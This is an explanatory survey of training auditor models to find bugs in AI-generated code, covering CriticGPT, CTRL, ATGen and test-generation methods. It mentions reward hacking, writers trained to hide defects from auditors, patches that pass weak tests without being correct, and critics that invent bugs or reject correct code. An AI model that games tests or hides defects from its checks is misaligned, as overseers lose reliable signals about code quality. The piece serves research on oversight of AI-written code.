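# Adversarially trained auditor models for detecting bugs in AI-generated code

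## The three roles: writer, auditor and adjudicator

In adversarial auditing of AI-generated code, one language model, the writer, writes a program, and a second, the auditor, which has been trained to find bugs, looks for defects in it. An adjudicator outside both models, often just a test run, decides whether each reported defect is real. The aim may be to catch bugs before the code ships, to improve the writer by using confirmed bugs as a training signal, or both.

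### Too much code to read

At some firms, models now write most new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures are Anthropic's count of its own product's work, but the share has clearly risen. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

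Other firms have already reached that point. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is merged. By the time the company met the target in the tenth month, each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so the study provides evidence of less thorough review but not of more bugs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding agents raised lines of code by 30% across 718 firms, with no statistically significant rise in finished output. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review.

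Testing is the usual substitute for reading code, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. One task, from the web framework Django, required passing a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The existing test used only a text password, so 25 patches that didn't convert other kinds of value to text passed it. Across the benchmark, Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones and rejected 2,184, about a fifth.

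*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks by the original tests, but 58.2% after an auditor model wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the accepted fix. The paper describes the drop as about a quarter of the passing patches, though 26.8 points out of 85 is closer to a third. Some of the rejected patches may be legitimate. A new test counted whenever the accepted fix passed it and the model's patch failed, which could penalise a choice that the issue had left open. Yu and colleagues added a step to loosen tests that fit the accepted fix too closely. This may partly explain their smaller drop, although their patches also came from other systems.

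### One bug, followed through

Suppose the task is to write `median(xs)`, a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The **writer**, the model that produces the code, submits this:

```
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle element. It correctly returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], and every test on an odd-length list passes. But a list of even length has no single middle element, and its median is the average of the middle two.

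The **auditor**, a separate model trained to find defects in the writer's code, reads the function and submits `assert median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5`, a line of Python that stops with an error if the equality is false. The **adjudicator** runs the line and confirms the report, because the function returns 3 and the assertion fails.

A failing assertion is not enough by itself, though. Had the auditor written `== 2`, the assertion would have failed just the same, and it would have shown nothing, because 2 is also wrong. The adjudicator needs its own source for the right answer. In training this is usually a reference solution, a program that everyone accepts as correct. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, write the check as two conditions. Let P be the writer's program, G the reference solution, x the proposed input and y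 the output that the auditor expects:

Valid(x, y): G(x) = y

Reveal(P, x, y): Valid(x, y) and P(x) ≠ y

Both conditions hold with y = 2.5, but with y = 2 the first one fails and the auditor earns nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a less demanding rule, under which the auditor supplies only the input. The report counts if the reference runs without error and the function under test returns something different, crashes or times out. Under that rule, the auditor would need to submit only [1, 2, 3, 4], without working out the 2.5.

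Models get expected outputs wrong often enough to matter. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites failed on the accepted patch. An adjudicator that trusted such tests would reject a lot of correct code.

Outside training there is usually no reference solution, so a person or another model may have to judge the auditor's report. For a security flaw, the adjudicator can be an attack that either works or fails. Formal proof is more thorough than any of these because it covers every input the specification allows, but somebody has to write the specification. When Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own specifications, it solved no more tasks than it had unaided, and only 56% of the specifications it produced in a separate trial passed their audit.

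The auditor in the median example is given the code, which makes this white-box auditing. In black-box auditing, it is given only the task description. Tang and colleagues argue for white-box auditing using a problem that asks for the smallest lantern light radius that leaves no part of a street dark. A flawed program checks the gaps between lanterns and the right-hand end of the street but doesn't check the left-hand end, and it passes all the public tests. An auditor that reads the code can notice the missing check and write a test with both lanterns far to the right, at positions 8 and 9 on a street of length 10. The program outputs 1, but the correct radius is 8. Without the code, an auditor would find that layout only by luck.

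Older tools also catch some bugs, but an auditor examines the particular program and makes a claim specific enough for the adjudicator to check. A fixed test suite runs the same inputs on every program, so the flawed median function would keep passing the odd-length tests. A static analyser checks source code against general rules without running it, and it would probably find nothing here because the function is valid Python, even though it doesn't compute the median correctly. A reward model, trained on human preferences to grade outputs, might give the function a low score, but the score wouldn't identify an input that anyone could run. *RLAC* (2025), which trains a writer and an auditor against each other, also warns that writers learn to exploit such scores, which is known as reward hacking.

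### Four outcomes

Code is either correct or defective, and the auditor either flags it or does not.

| | Auditor flags the code | Auditor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is defective** | Detection | Silent failure |
| **Code is correct** | False alarm | Clean pass |

A detection also needs the adjudicator's confirmation. If the auditor flags the flawed median with `== 2`, the code is defective, but the report is wrong and the bug has not been found.

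In a toy example in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) value these cells from the point of view of the person in charge: 1.0 for a clean pass, 0.5 for a detection, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1.0 for a silent failure. They also assign 0.1 to abstention, a case outside the table in which the writer declines to submit any code. They intend the numbers only as a ranking. The ranking itself reflects a judgement that an undetected bug is worse than a wasted investigation and that submitting no code is better than either.

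How often each outcome occurs depends on how much of the code is defective. *Honesty Is a Race* tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, before any auditor training, on 674 short Python programs, half of which had a planted defect. The model flagged 62% of the defective programs and 29% of the correct ones, so about two-thirds of its flags were right. If only one program in ten were defective and the same rates held, fewer than one flag in five would be right. Training also needs to include correct programs, because an auditor that saw only buggy code would learn to flag everything.

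### The training vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A policy is the model viewed as a source of probabilities, where π(a|s) is the probability that it produces output a in response to prompt s. Saying that a writer is "paid" for something is shorthand for this training process. Agarwal and colleagues similarly use "incentive" to mean that the training signal locally raises the probability of a behaviour, without implying any conscious reasoning about rewards.

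Two training methods recur in this literature. The first is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other. If output i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the writer produces four versions of `median` and one of them survives the audit, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The survivor's advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The update then makes the survivor more likely and the others less so. A limit called clipping restrains how far a single update can shift these probabilities, and a penalty, the KL term, discourages the policy from drifting far from a fixed reference model.

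*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when every output in a GRPO group succeeds or every output fails, all the advantages are zero, so the model has nothing to learn from apart from the KL term. An auditor therefore learns nothing from a program if all its sampled reports on that program are wrong. Tang and colleagues train with a GRPO variant from *DAPO* (2025) that raises the upper clipping limit, so that a rare success, such as the one test that breaks a program, can change the model more.

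The other method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), works from pairs of outputs, a better one a⁺ and a worse one a⁻. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents it as a way to train on preferences directly, with no separate reinforcement-learning step. With π₀ for a frozen reference copy of the model, the loss to minimise is

−log σ( β log(π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s)) − β log(π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s)) )

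The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to π₀. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of a⁺, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises that of a⁻. In the running example, a⁺ could be a version of `median` that averages the middle two elements, and a⁻ the flawed version. *RLAC* forms its pairs by having the auditor propose one check for each of several outputs. Outputs that pass their check become a⁺, and those that fail become a⁻.

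### Three uses that are easy to confuse

An auditor can be used just to review finished code. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes to its codebase before they merge. The reviewer's findings can lead to a fix, but they don't change the writer's weights.

The auditor's findings can also set the writer's reward. *RLAC* has the simplest rule. If the adjudicator confirms the reported failure, the auditor gets 1 and the writer 0; otherwise, the writer gets 1 and the auditor 0. Training both models on these rewards in the same loop is called joint training. The auditor can also be frozen, so that its weights stay fixed while the writer learns. During training, Tang and colleagues show the auditor's test to the model that repairs the code, but only as a hint, because the expected output may be wrong. Their system falls outside this use because the reward for the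 repair comes from a hidden test suite.

The third use reverses the writer's goal, rewarding it for code that contains a defect the auditor misses, to give the auditor harder practice. This writer would be unsuitable for deployment. The table shows the writer's reward for the median task under each use. The second row uses the *RLAC* rule, and the third uses the simplest possible rule.

| Use | Flawed median, bug confirmed | Flawed median, bug missed | Correct median |
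|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | none | none | none |
| Findings reward the writer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer paid to hide defects | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third rows differ only in the last column. In the second row, the writer can earn full reward by writing correct code, but it earns the same reward for a bug that the auditor overlooks. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this tie by giving silent failures a separate reward, which requires an independent check of whether the code was correct.

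Writing deliberately bad code is not enough to count as the third use. Yu and colleagues prompt a model to take an accepted fix and introduce a subtle fault that still passes the existing tests, and then have a model write new tests to reject the result. The writer hides bugs on instruction but is not rewarded for escaping detection, so it does not get better at hiding them from one round to the next.

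## Training an auditor to describe bugs in words

The auditor in the median example reported the bug as a test. It could also have written a comment, such as "for a list of even length, this returns the upper of the two middle elements instead of their average". Comments can cover problems that are awkward to test, such as an insecure design, and a person can read them to see what to fix. But nobody can run a comment to check whether it is true, so the training reward has to come from somewhere else. Researchers usually call auditors that write comments critics, and their comments critiques.

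### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique text summaries, not code. They worried that if people rate a model's answers without checking them carefully, the model can learn to write answers that look good but are wrong. They fine-tuned the critics to imitate critiques written by people, without reinforcement learning.

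To test whether the critiques helped, some labelers wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers then looked for flaws, some alone and some with eight model-written critiques. Labelers with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The share of valid critiques was about the same in both groups (71% and 73%), so the extra finds did not come from accepting whatever the model suggested.

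A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries for the same question and comparing two ways of choosing between them. The first method took the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. The second had the model critique both summaries, asked a person how serious each criticism was, and took the summary with the milder criticism. Using the model's ratings led to better choices, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models, which suggests that the models recognised flaws that their critiques left out. Results on four artificial tasks were mixed, with critiques working better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues point out that the gap could also arise if a model recognised the writing style of a labeler whose summaries were often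 poor, which would help it choose without identifying a specific flaw to criticise.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) moved from summaries to code. It introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model built to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI used those ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict people's ratings and then trains the chat model on the reward model's scores.

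CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. One task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A path in a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass this check, and CriticGPT flagged the problem. It also criticized the function for opening the file only for reading, although the task did not require anything more.

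Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors planted. A contractor took an answer from ChatGPT, added a subtle bug to the code and described the bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI also gave the contractors an existing critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to find.

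The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall.

Planting the bug makes critiques much easier to rate. A contractor reading unaltered code may not know whether it has a bug, and may struggle to check an obscure claim about it. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on any other question. When McAleese and colleagues left the planted bugs out of the training data, the critics did much worse, at least in GPT-4's automated ratings.

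A reward model then learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trained the critic to score well on it. PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. This training never directly checks that a reported bug is real. The critic earns reward for critiques that the contractors would probably have ranked highly, so catching the planted bug matters only because it helps a critique rank well.

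The last component is a search that runs whenever CriticGPT writes a critique. The program forces the model to start a quotation from the code, samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces each of those to start another quotation, and so on for four rounds, which gives 28 candidates in all. The final choice is the critique c that maximises

RM(c) + λ · n(c)

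where RM(c) is the reward model's score, n(c) is the number of quoted passages and λ is a bonus for length. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. At λ = 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but at λ = 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A higher λ therefore brings in more real bugs and more invented ones, and whoever runs the critic can change the balance without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues mostly used a setting that produced four comments on average. They did not know which balance would be best for RLHF.

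### What CriticGPT found

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondly because they didn't know particular libraries. Some of the models' advantage therefore comes from length, since a longer critique is more likely to include any given bug.

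For naturally occurring bugs, McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had already found a clear problem. The results were closer:

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone vs person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT vs person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
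| CriticGPT vs ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

These figures show how often one critique was preferred to another, with a tie counted as half a win, and do not measure bugs found. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), claims that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", which is a generous description of the second row.

The table also shows no advantage for the team over the model alone. Involving a person helped by reducing false claims. People working alone invented the fewest bugs, CriticGPT invented many more, and the team fell in between. The team's critiques were more thorough than a person's but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. This fits how the contractors worked, since they often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

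McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques marked only 6% as similarly poor. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had already read its critique.

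In the most direct test of whether critiques help people judge code, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code, and critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The critic was an early version without the search, so this is weak evidence against the finished system, but no other experiment scored people against a known right answer.

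The CriticGPT results also complicate the finding that models recognise some flaws they do not explain, because they show that writing a critique can turn up a flaw that a yes-or-no judgement misses. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to decide whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

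### Rewarding the repair

Another way to train a critic is to reward it when its critique leads to a better answer. *RL4F* (2023), which predates CriticGPT, first trained a critic on example critiques, then used PPO to reward it for the quality of the corrected answers. GPT-3 wrote and corrected the answers, and it stayed fixed throughout.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to competitive programming with a system called CTRL. The writer produces a program y′ for a problem x, the critic writes a critique c, and the writer uses it to produce a revised program y. The reward R(y) is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the expected reward

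J = E[R(y)], with c drawn from Q(·|x, y′) and y drawn from π(·|x, y′, c)

where Q is the critic and π is the writer, whose weights never change. The signal is noisy, because a good critique can still lead to a failed revision. Xie and colleagues found PPO unstable here and switched to GRPO.

Training began with a supervised stage because an untrained critic rarely writes anything useful. Each program was run against tests, and the model received a hint based on the result. If the program failed only some tests, the hint contained the error message and the failing case. If it failed all of them, the hint suggested starting again. The model wrote a critique using the hint, then trained on that critique with the hint removed, so the finished critic works without running the code.

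The writer and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, in its 32-billion-parameter version. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the results were as follows, in percentages of all problems:

| Source of the critique | Wrong program fixed | Correct program broken | Passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | – | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained critic | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
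| After the supervised stage | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| The same critic, five rounds | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 |

The column of broken programs shows the harm done by false alarms. Only 7.88% of the first attempts were correct, and revision based on the untrained critic's comments broke almost a quarter of those. After the critic's supervised stage, revision broke more than a third, which cancelled out the extra repairs. Reinforcement learning cut this to about one in nine, since a critique gets no reward if it leads the writer to break a working program.

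The reward still does not check whether the critique is true. If the writer responds to a mistaken comment by rewriting the whole program, and the new version passes, the critique earns full reward. It also earns full reward if the writer ignores a false alarm and leaves a correct program unchanged. Xie and colleagues report that revisions guided by CTRL differed more from the original code than revisions after self-critique, which they interpret as a willingness to recommend major changes. Rewarding successful repairs seems to train the critic to give useful advice more than to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. Its macro F1, a combined score for the two kinds of program, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the supervised stage and then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning.

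The critic also helped a stronger writer, but not on every benchmark. With GPT-4o as the writer, five rounds of CTRL's critiques raised the CodeContests score from 20.6% to 25.5%, while GPT-4o's own critiques left it unchanged. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o scored 34.1% with the trained critic and 35.5% with the untrained one. With Qwen as the writer on LiveCodeBench, revision also increased the share of programs that ran out of time from 10.5% to 16.6%.

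*Critique-RL* (2025) addresses the weakness in judging by training a separate critic in two stages of reinforcement learning. The training aims to improve both the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and the usefulness of its feedback. The paper criticises earlier work for neglecting this combination.

### Why critics report bugs that are not there

A critic can write a plausible complaint about any program, including a correct one. If the complaint is written as a test, running it against a reference solution would expose the mistake, but a false comment can go unnoticed until someone refutes it. Training can make false complaints more common. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so rewarding catches alone would encourage both. Most of CriticGPT's training code also contained a planted bug, so there was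 nearly always something to report.

CriticGPT's main evaluations used only code with known bugs, so they give little information about how often a critic flags a correct program as defective. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this for five general-purpose models not specially trained as auditors. They used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with one correct and one defective program. The models read the task and the code, without running tests, and decided whether the code met the requirement.

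Each model worked under three prompts. The simplest asked only for a yes or no, the next asked for an explanation as well, and the fullest also asked for corrected code whenever the answer was no. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on the two larger benchmarks. (Jin and Chen call these errors false negatives, because they count "correct" as the positive answer.)

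| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, full prompt | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 74.3 |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs, and the full prompt made all five worse. The full prompt required the verdict first, so the explanation could not change it. The wording alone may have made the models worse, since it required further work only after a "no". Asking for an explanation without a fix had less consistent effects, sharply raising GPT-4o's false alarms but lowering Mistral's.

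The stricter prompts caught more bugs, but there were few left to catch. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of the defective programs when asked only for a verdict, and almost none under the full prompt. If one program in ten were defective, about 23% of its rejections would be right with the verdict-only prompt and only about 11% with the full one, barely better than rejecting programs at random, which would be right 10% of the time.

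Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these false alarms by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) described a supposed logic error, often without a checkable example. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that was not in the task, 13.2% on a supposed boundary error and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

Correct rejections often came with the wrong diagnosis. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a defective HumanEval program, its explanation matched the symptom 98.2% of the time but the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. A developer who followed an explanation that named the wrong type of bug could fix the wrong thing.

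The five models behind these rates date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. Benchmark tasks can also be vague, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a model may have rejected a program because it read the task in another reasonable way. That could explain some of the MBPP figures, but not why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many of the same programs when the prompt changed.

Jin and Chen reduced false alarms by running the fix that a model proposed alongside the original program, on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they reversed the model's rejection. Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while a few more defective programs got through. Teams without good tests could expect less improvement, because the method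 relied partly on the benchmark's tests. If a team already had such tests, it could have run them on the original programs and rejected far fewer correct ones to begin with.

### The price of judging a comment

When no test can show whether a comment is correct, a person has to judge it. Collecting these comparisons took OpenAI several months, even though the contractors knew where the planted bug was. The contractors also tended to overrate critiques they had written themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that bugs invented by the critic sometimes misled contractors into making labelling mistakes, which can affect the ratings used to train the critic.

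Planted bugs reduce this problem but narrow what the critic learns. Before the search was added, CriticGPT was less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to plant bugs that look more like a writer's own mistakes.

A model can judge explanations more cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the critic. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to grade the explanations in their study, including its own, even though it had rejected most of the correct MBPP programs when asked to explain its verdicts. The grades may still be sound, because comparing an explanation with a known bug is easier than finding the bug. A judge that isn't given the known bug would be a poor source of reward, because the critic would learn to repeat the judge's false alarms.

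Human judgement carries the same risk. If contractors give high ratings to confident claims about libraries they don't know, the reward model will learn to do the same, and reinforcement learning will make such claims more common. McAleese and colleagues assumed that ratings made with CriticGPT's help would eventually lead to a writer that produces fewer bugs. They did not test this because that required running RLHF both with and without the critic, which they considered too expensive.

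## Training an auditor to prove bugs with tests

A test pairs an input with the output a correct program should return. It explains less than a comment, but a machine can run it in a fraction of a second, so the training reward doesn't have to depend on contractors' ratings.

### Soundness and discriminating power

A useful test has two properties. It is sound if correct code passes it, and discriminating if defective code fails it. A test can have one without the other, as four possible tests of `median` show:

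| Test | Correct function | Flawed function | Sound | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `median([3,1,2]) == 2` | passes | passes | yes | no |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` | fails | fails | no | yes |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` | fails | passes | no | no |
| `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | passes | fails | yes | yes |

Only the last test is evidence of a bug. The test that expects 3 is the most harmful because it rejects a correct function and accepts the flawed one.

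Untrained models struggle to write tests that have both an input that exposes a bug and a correct expected output. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, found that tests sampled without a target tended to have correct outputs but easy inputs. When the prompt asked for a test that would break a given program, the inputs exposed more bugs, but the expected outputs were wrong more often. The share of tests with both properties was similar either way, at 13.53% and 14.71%. Inputs that break a program are often unusual cases, for which the correct output is harder to work out.

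Researchers disagree about how hard that last step is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *ATGEN* that predicting the output takes about as much reasoning as writing the program. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that it can be much easier, because one test covers only one case. The difficulty depends on the input. Most people can find the median of four numbers without knowing how to program, but a large input may require working through a whole algorithm by hand.

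### How ATGen trains an auditor

ATGen, the system that Li and colleagues built, is a white-box auditor. It reads a programming problem and a defective program, then writes one input and the output it expects. GRPO trains it on a reward with three equally weighted terms:

R = w · (R_acc + R_attack + R_format)

The first term rewards a sound test, one for which the reference solution returns the expected output. The second rewards a sound test that also makes the defective program crash or return something else. The third rewards the required layout, with the reasoning and the answer in separate marked blocks. If each term is worth 1, the test that expects 2 from [3, 1, 2] earns 2 points, the test that expects 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4] earns 1, and the one that expects 2.5 earns all 3.

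Changing the reward terms shifted the balance between soundness and discrimination without producing many more useful tests. In trials without the adversarial part, one version rewarded any input that exposed the bug, even if the expected output was wrong. With this version, 62.56% of inputs exposed a bug and 44.67% of tests were sound, compared with 47.09% and 65.64% with the three terms above. The share of tests that were both sound and discriminating stayed at about 30%.

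Li and colleagues therefore tried to make the practice material harder. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, only the problem text and sampled several solutions. They kept a solution if it passed the auditor's current test but failed at least one test in the human-written suite. Suppose the auditor's current test is the one that expects 2.5 from [1, 2, 3, 4]. The flawed median fails this test, so it is no longer useful. A program that averages the middle two elements without sorting the list first is also wrong, but it passes because this list is already in order. It would replace the flawed median in the training data.

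The paper reports no update to GPT-4o-mini's weights at any stage, although it describes the model as an adversary that crafts harder bugs as the auditor improves. The sampling prompt contains no mention of the auditor's test and no request for a bug. GPT-4o-mini makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout, and the filter selects the ones that the current test misses. Hard examples can therefore be scarce. With up to 10 sampling attempts per program, 17.1% of the programs were adversarial, and raising the limit to 30 increased this only to 23.7%. The extra attempts also lowered soundness from 74.09% to 70.69%.

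An alternative was to prompt GPT-4o-mini to write a program with a hidden flaw that passed the current test. This was cheaper, but the resulting auditor found fewer bugs than one trained on a fixed set of ordinary mistakes. In a related result, training on planted bugs made CriticGPT less thorough on natural ones.

Li and colleagues evaluated the auditors on 911 defective programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models and one larger commercial model were:

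| Auditor | Sound tests (%) | Sound and discriminating tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.56 | 14.37 |
| UTGen, trained on fixed examples | 31.83 | 16.24 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 41.16 | 23.38 |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed bugs | 71.56 | 34.02 |
| ATGen, replacing every program | 74.97 | 34.57 |
| ATGen, replacing programs it can already break | 74.42 | 36.99 |

Prasad and colleagues trained an auditor called UTGen. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on ordinary bugs. Adversarial training added at most three percentage points, or about 27 of the 911 programs.

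A later comparison found an even smaller effect. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained ATGen again on another set of contest problems, along with plain GRPO and their own method, SCALF. The table gives the percentage of tests that were both sound and discriminating on three benchmarks, again with 7-billion-parameter models:

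| Auditor | CodeContests+ | TestCase-Eval | MBPP+Fix (Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.98 | 4.64 | 18.82 |
| Plain GRPO | 25.17 | 8.98 | 27.06 |
| ATGen | 25.86 | 9.22 | 28.24 |
| SCALF | 28.83 | 11.37 | 31.18 |

ATGen beats plain GRPO by only three of the 437 evaluation tasks in CodeContests+. Gan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their plain GRPO used a slightly different reward, so this is not a clean test of adversarial training. Still, neither paper shows a large benefit from adversarial training at this size.

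SCALF learns more than ATGen from near misses, where the auditor finds an input that exposes the bug but predicts the wrong output. ATGen gives no reward for finding the input in these cases. SCALF shows a copy of the auditor the correct output and the results of running the programs, then trains the auditor to match the copy's predictions. Adding this step to plain GRPO turned 30.2% of near misses on CodeContests+ into successful tests, while 13.2% no longer exposed the bug. SCALF also scores each stage of the reasoning separately, so a good bug analysis and a careless output prediction can get different scores.

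### Soundness first, then counterexamples

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Test Cases Scaling (TCS), which teaches the two properties one after the other. TCS uses the same model weights for the writer and the auditor. The writer's reward comes only from the dataset's own tests, whereas in *RLAC* and Code-A1, which train the two roles against each other, it depends on the auditor's findings.

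TCS stores the model's recent programs in a buffer and trains the auditor on them, so the auditor sees mistakes similar to those the model currently makes. In the first stage, the auditor receives a reward of 1 for any sound test, while in the second the test must also make the audited program fail.

Neither stage rewards copying an example from the problem statement. In the first stage, the auditor can earn full reward with trivial tests such as `median([5]) == 5`. Once about 75% of its tests are sound, training empties the buffer, admits only programs that run but fail a dataset test, and switches to the second reward. A crash or timeout also counts as a failure.

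One rewarded test concerns a football match. The program receives the score at a few moments and must find the largest number of draws the scoreboard could have shown. The auditor proposed the scores 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3, with an expected answer of 4 (0:0, 1:1, 2:2 and 3:3). The reference returned 4, but the writer's program counted 2:2 twice and returned 5.

Xu and colleagues start with soundness because a weak model hardly ever earns the second reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that reward stayed near zero for long periods, and GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Stronger models may not need the first stage. ATGen did about as well when Li and colleagues rewarded only complete successes, though their untrained models already succeeded on 7% to 14% of programs.

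To measure the finished auditor, Xu and colleagues used its tests to choose among programs. For each problem, the model wrote 16 or 32 programs and one test for each. Every program then ran on every test, and the program that passed the most became the answer. No reference solution took part in the choice. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the 7-billion-parameter model on TACO, a set of contest problems that also supplied the training data, and on LiveCodeBench:

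| Training | TACO, single attempt | TACO, chosen by own tests | LiveCodeBench, single attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.36 | 18.67 | 28.56 | 43.01 |
| Supervised, fixed examples | 18.92 | 27.32 | 32.14 | 44.67 |
| TCS | 24.09 | 35.35 | 37.03 | 48.79 |

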